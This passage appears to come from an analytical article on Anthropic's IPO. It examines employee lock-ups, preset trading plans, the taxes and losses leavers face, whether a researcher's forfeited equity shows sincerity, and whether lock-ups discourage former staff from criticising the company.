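Most listed companies let ordinary staff trade freely for a few weeks after each set of results. Even for directors and executives, only 13% of S&P 100 companies require or encourage trading solely through preset plans, according to a Gibson Dunn report cited by Wallstreetcn, relaying The Information. Anthropic reportedly wanted the preset-plan rule so that it could keep sharing sensitive information widely inside the company. Amodei gives staff long talks twice a month, and the more they learn from him, the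 easier it is to accuse them of insider trading.

The rule can help safety by giving some employees a financial reason to want problems disclosed. An employee can set up a valid plan only if she knows no material information that the public lacks. If Anthropic were hiding a serious break-in, the people who knew about it could not lawfully start selling their shares until the news came out or was no longer material. But an employee whose plan is already running knows exactly when her shares will sell, and may hope that no bad news comes out before then.

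Former employees face some of these rules but probably not all of them:

| Rule | Current staff | Former staff |
|---|---|---|
| Vesting | Continues | Usually stops on the day they leave |
| Lock-up | Applies, with 10% free on the first day | Applies, with 10% free on the first day |
| 35% release after annual results | Applies | Probably applies, since the lock-up treats them as one group |
| Preset sale plans | Required for most after the early windows | Probably not required, since accounts of the rule mention only employees |
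| Insider trading law | Applies | Applies to secrets they learned at work |

A person who left before the listing may therefore be able to sell the last of her shares sooner than a colleague who stayed. Her shares may still face other legal limits. Cooley's *shares eligible for future sale*, a model text for prospectuses, explains that stock from RSUs and options often counts as "restricted securities", which holders can sell publicly only after registration or under an exemption.

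### What a fall in the price does to a leaver

Anthropic's shares reached $115 on their first day and closed at $97.17. By the following Tuesday they had fallen as low as $80.01, below the offer price. On the day before Anthropic's debut, eight of the ten largest US listings were trading below their offer price, with an average return of minus 23.1%, according to Neil Wilson of Saxo Bank, quoted in Gulf News. If Anthropic's shares fell 23.1% from their offer price, they would trade at about $64.

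Consider the researcher who leaves in month 18, just before the listing, with 15,000 units. She sells 1,500 shares at the first day's closing price, for $145,755, and the other 13,500 in 2027. Before tax, her outcome depends on the later price:

| Price in 2027 | What she collects in total | What the 25,000 lost units would be worth |
|---|---|---|
| $120 | $1.77 million | $3.00 million |
| $83 | $1.27 million | $2.08 million |
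| $64 | $1.01 million | $1.60 million |
| $41.50 | $706,000 | $1.04 million |

At $64, the lock-up costs her about $448,000 compared with selling everything on the first day. In every row, though, the units she gave up by leaving would be worth more than all the shares she kept.

Tax makes a fall in the share price worse for the employee, because the US taxes RSUs as income when she receives the shares. She owes tax on $1.245 million even if the price then halves. At a combined rate of 45%, Anthropic would withhold 6,750 shares and leave her with 8,250. If she sold a tenth of those on the first day and the rest at $41.50, she would end up with about $388,000. The $560,000 paid in tax would be 59% of the two amounts combined. She could use her loss on the shares to offset other investment gains, but only $3,000 a year of ordinary income.

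### Leaving SpaceX or OpenAI

SpaceX gave its staff less early access to cash. No existing shareholders sold in its IPO, according to The Standard, and it staggered its lock-up so that another 12.9 billion shares become available by mid-2027. Its staff generally have less at stake, though. CNN put the number of new millionaires at about 4,400 in a workforce of 22,000, or one in five, compared with 96% at Anthropic. The SpaceX figures include rocket engineers and factory workers as well as the people who build AI at xAI, so they are a poor guide to what a typical xAI researcher has at stake.

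The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2025 that OpenAI was dropping its six-month vesting cliff so that new employees could take risks without fearing dismissal before their first shares vested. With the change, someone who left in month four with the 40,000-share grant would keep about 3,333 shares instead of none.

But people who leave OpenAI have to wait longer. Until the company lists, they depend on tender offers to sell their shares, and afterwards they would probably face a lock-up. If OpenAI listed in June 2027 with the customary 180-day lock-up, someone who resigned this autumn might not be able to sell freely until December 2027. OpenAI has not published its lock-up terms, and it could copy Anthropic's first-day release.

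### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon had worked at Anthropic for four months when he resigned in September 2026 with his warning about extinction. None of his Anthropic shares had vested. He still had equity in OpenAI, which he also accused of acting irresponsibly, and he later promised to donate that equity.

If his grant had matched the example, he gave up 40,000 units. They were worth about $2.4 million at the $58.90 that investors had paid in early summer, which is a fairer measure than $83 because nobody knew the offer price in September. With a six-month cliff, staying two more months would have earned him 5,000 units, worth about $295,000 at the same price. He could then have left with some shares, in roughly the month of the listing, and given the same warning.

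His OpenAI equity gave him a possible interest in harming Anthropic, since OpenAI might gain the customers that Anthropic lost. But he criticised both companies in the same statement, which suggests he wasn't trying to promote OpenAI. The equity also meant he would still be wealthy after giving up his other fortune, which probably made that decision easier.

The promise to donate addresses the first concern better than the second. Once he has given the equity away, he will no longer profit if OpenAI does well. Until then, he might not keep the promise, and OpenAI's shares are hard to transfer before a listing. He made the promise after resigning, so it is weak evidence of what he was thinking when he resigned, though it suggests he cared how the shareholding looked.

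### Giving up shares as evidence of sincerity

People often treat a sacrifice like Coxon's as proof of sincerity, and it is some evidence of it. Suppose half of the people who might quit with a public warning believe the warning, and the other half want attention. If 10% of the believers would give up $2.4 million to quit this way, but only 2% of the attention-seekers would, then five out of six people who do so are believers.

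The argument weakens quickly if people who leave give up less than they appear to. AI companies compete hard for researchers, and a rival may offer new shares to replace the old ones. If a replacement grant made both groups equally willing to leave, we could not tell from a resignation which group someone belonged to. Where people go next therefore matters. Joe Benton left Anthropic for METR, a nonprofit that has no shares to offer him, so his departure is stronger evidence than a move to another frontier company would have been.

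The money people lose by leaving is also separate from what they lose by speaking out. Coxon would have lost the same Anthropic units if he had resigned quietly, so the loss shows that he badly wanted to leave but not why. Daniel Kokotajlo's case at OpenAI in 2024 is better evidence about speaking out, because he could have protected his vested equity by promising to keep quiet. Coxon's public warning put his OpenAI equity at some risk, but only to the extent that it lowered OpenAI's value.

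A sacrifice doesn't show that a warning is true, because a person can give up millions over a mistaken belief. Someone who expects AI to end civilisation soon may also not value shares highly. Coxon's forfeited shares are a reason to take his account of his own beliefs seriously, but his claims about Anthropic and OpenAI still need to be judged on their merits.

### Whether a lock-up keeps former staff quiet

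A lock-up agreement restricts when people can sell their shares, but not what they can say. It can only discourage criticism indirectly, because a former employee who speaks out might lower the value of shares she can't yet sell. Coxon had no Anthropic shares to lock up, so this could not have affected him.

The researcher who left in month 18 has 13,500 locked shares, worth about $1.12 million at the offer price. If she published something that lowered the price by 2%, she would lose roughly $22,400. She could avoid most of that loss by waiting until May. For an early employee with $100 million of stock, 90% of it locked, the same fall would cost $1.8 million. The early employee has a much bigger reason to wait, but can also afford the loss far more easily.

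Waiting may not help a former employee who knows something serious. Insider trading law still applies after she leaves, so if she knows a material secret from her job, she can't lawfully sell her shares while it stays secret, even after the lock-up ends. The incentive to keep quiet is therefore strongest for criticism that uses no secrets, such as an argument that the company's safety plan is inadequate, though such criticism is also less likely to move the share price.

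In *The Expiration of IPO Share Lockups* (2001), the best-known study of what happens when lock-ups end, Laura Field and Gordon Hanka examined 1,948 agreements. They found that when the restrictions ended, trading volume rose permanently by about 40% and share prices fell by an average of 1.5% over three days, after adjusting for the market. Both effects were much larger at companies backed by venture capitalists, who sold more aggressively than executives and other shareholders.

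A 1.5% fall, the ordinary effect of an expiry, would cost the researcher about $17,000, which gives her little reason to worry. But Anthropic's releases are unusually large, and the first five could free more shares than were sold in the whole public offering. The market strategist Michael Kramer, quoted by Financial Express, compares the company to the chipmaker Cerebras, whose shares held up after its May IPO but fell in late September as its lock-up unwound. A leaver who expects a similar fall will want to sell on the first possible day and will probably not want to cause bad news the week before.

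Ending the restrictions may also lead more people to leave. On the day Anthropic began trading, Palazzolo raised this possibility in *Will Anthropic’s IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?*, and research on earlier IPOs suggests it is real. In *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?*, Shai Bernstein (2015) compared companies that completed an IPO with companies that filed for one and then withdrew. Stronger companies may be more likely to go ahead, which would bias a simple comparison, so he used swings in the Nasdaq index during the two months after filing. These swings affect whether a company lists but should have little to do with the quality of its research.

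He found that going public made inventors more likely to leave and lowered the quality of the work of those who stayed, measured by how often later patents cited theirs. The companies made up for some of this by hiring new inventors and buying other firms. His inventors were not safety researchers, and his companies were far smaller than Anthropic. Because most of its staff are less than halfway through their first grants, Anthropic may also lose fewer people at first than the study suggests. But if the pattern holds, more employees will leave in 2027 with money and first-hand knowledge of how the company works.

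A fairer test of whether lock-ups silence people would therefore look only at those who left before November 2026 and still held vested shares. They have already resigned, so if they suddenly become more critical once they can sell, the lock-up is a likely reason. An increase in criticism from all former staff soon after the two big releases of staff shares, in early 2027 and by 17 May, would be weaker evidence, because we would see the same increase if people resigned once they could sell and spoke as soon as they were out.
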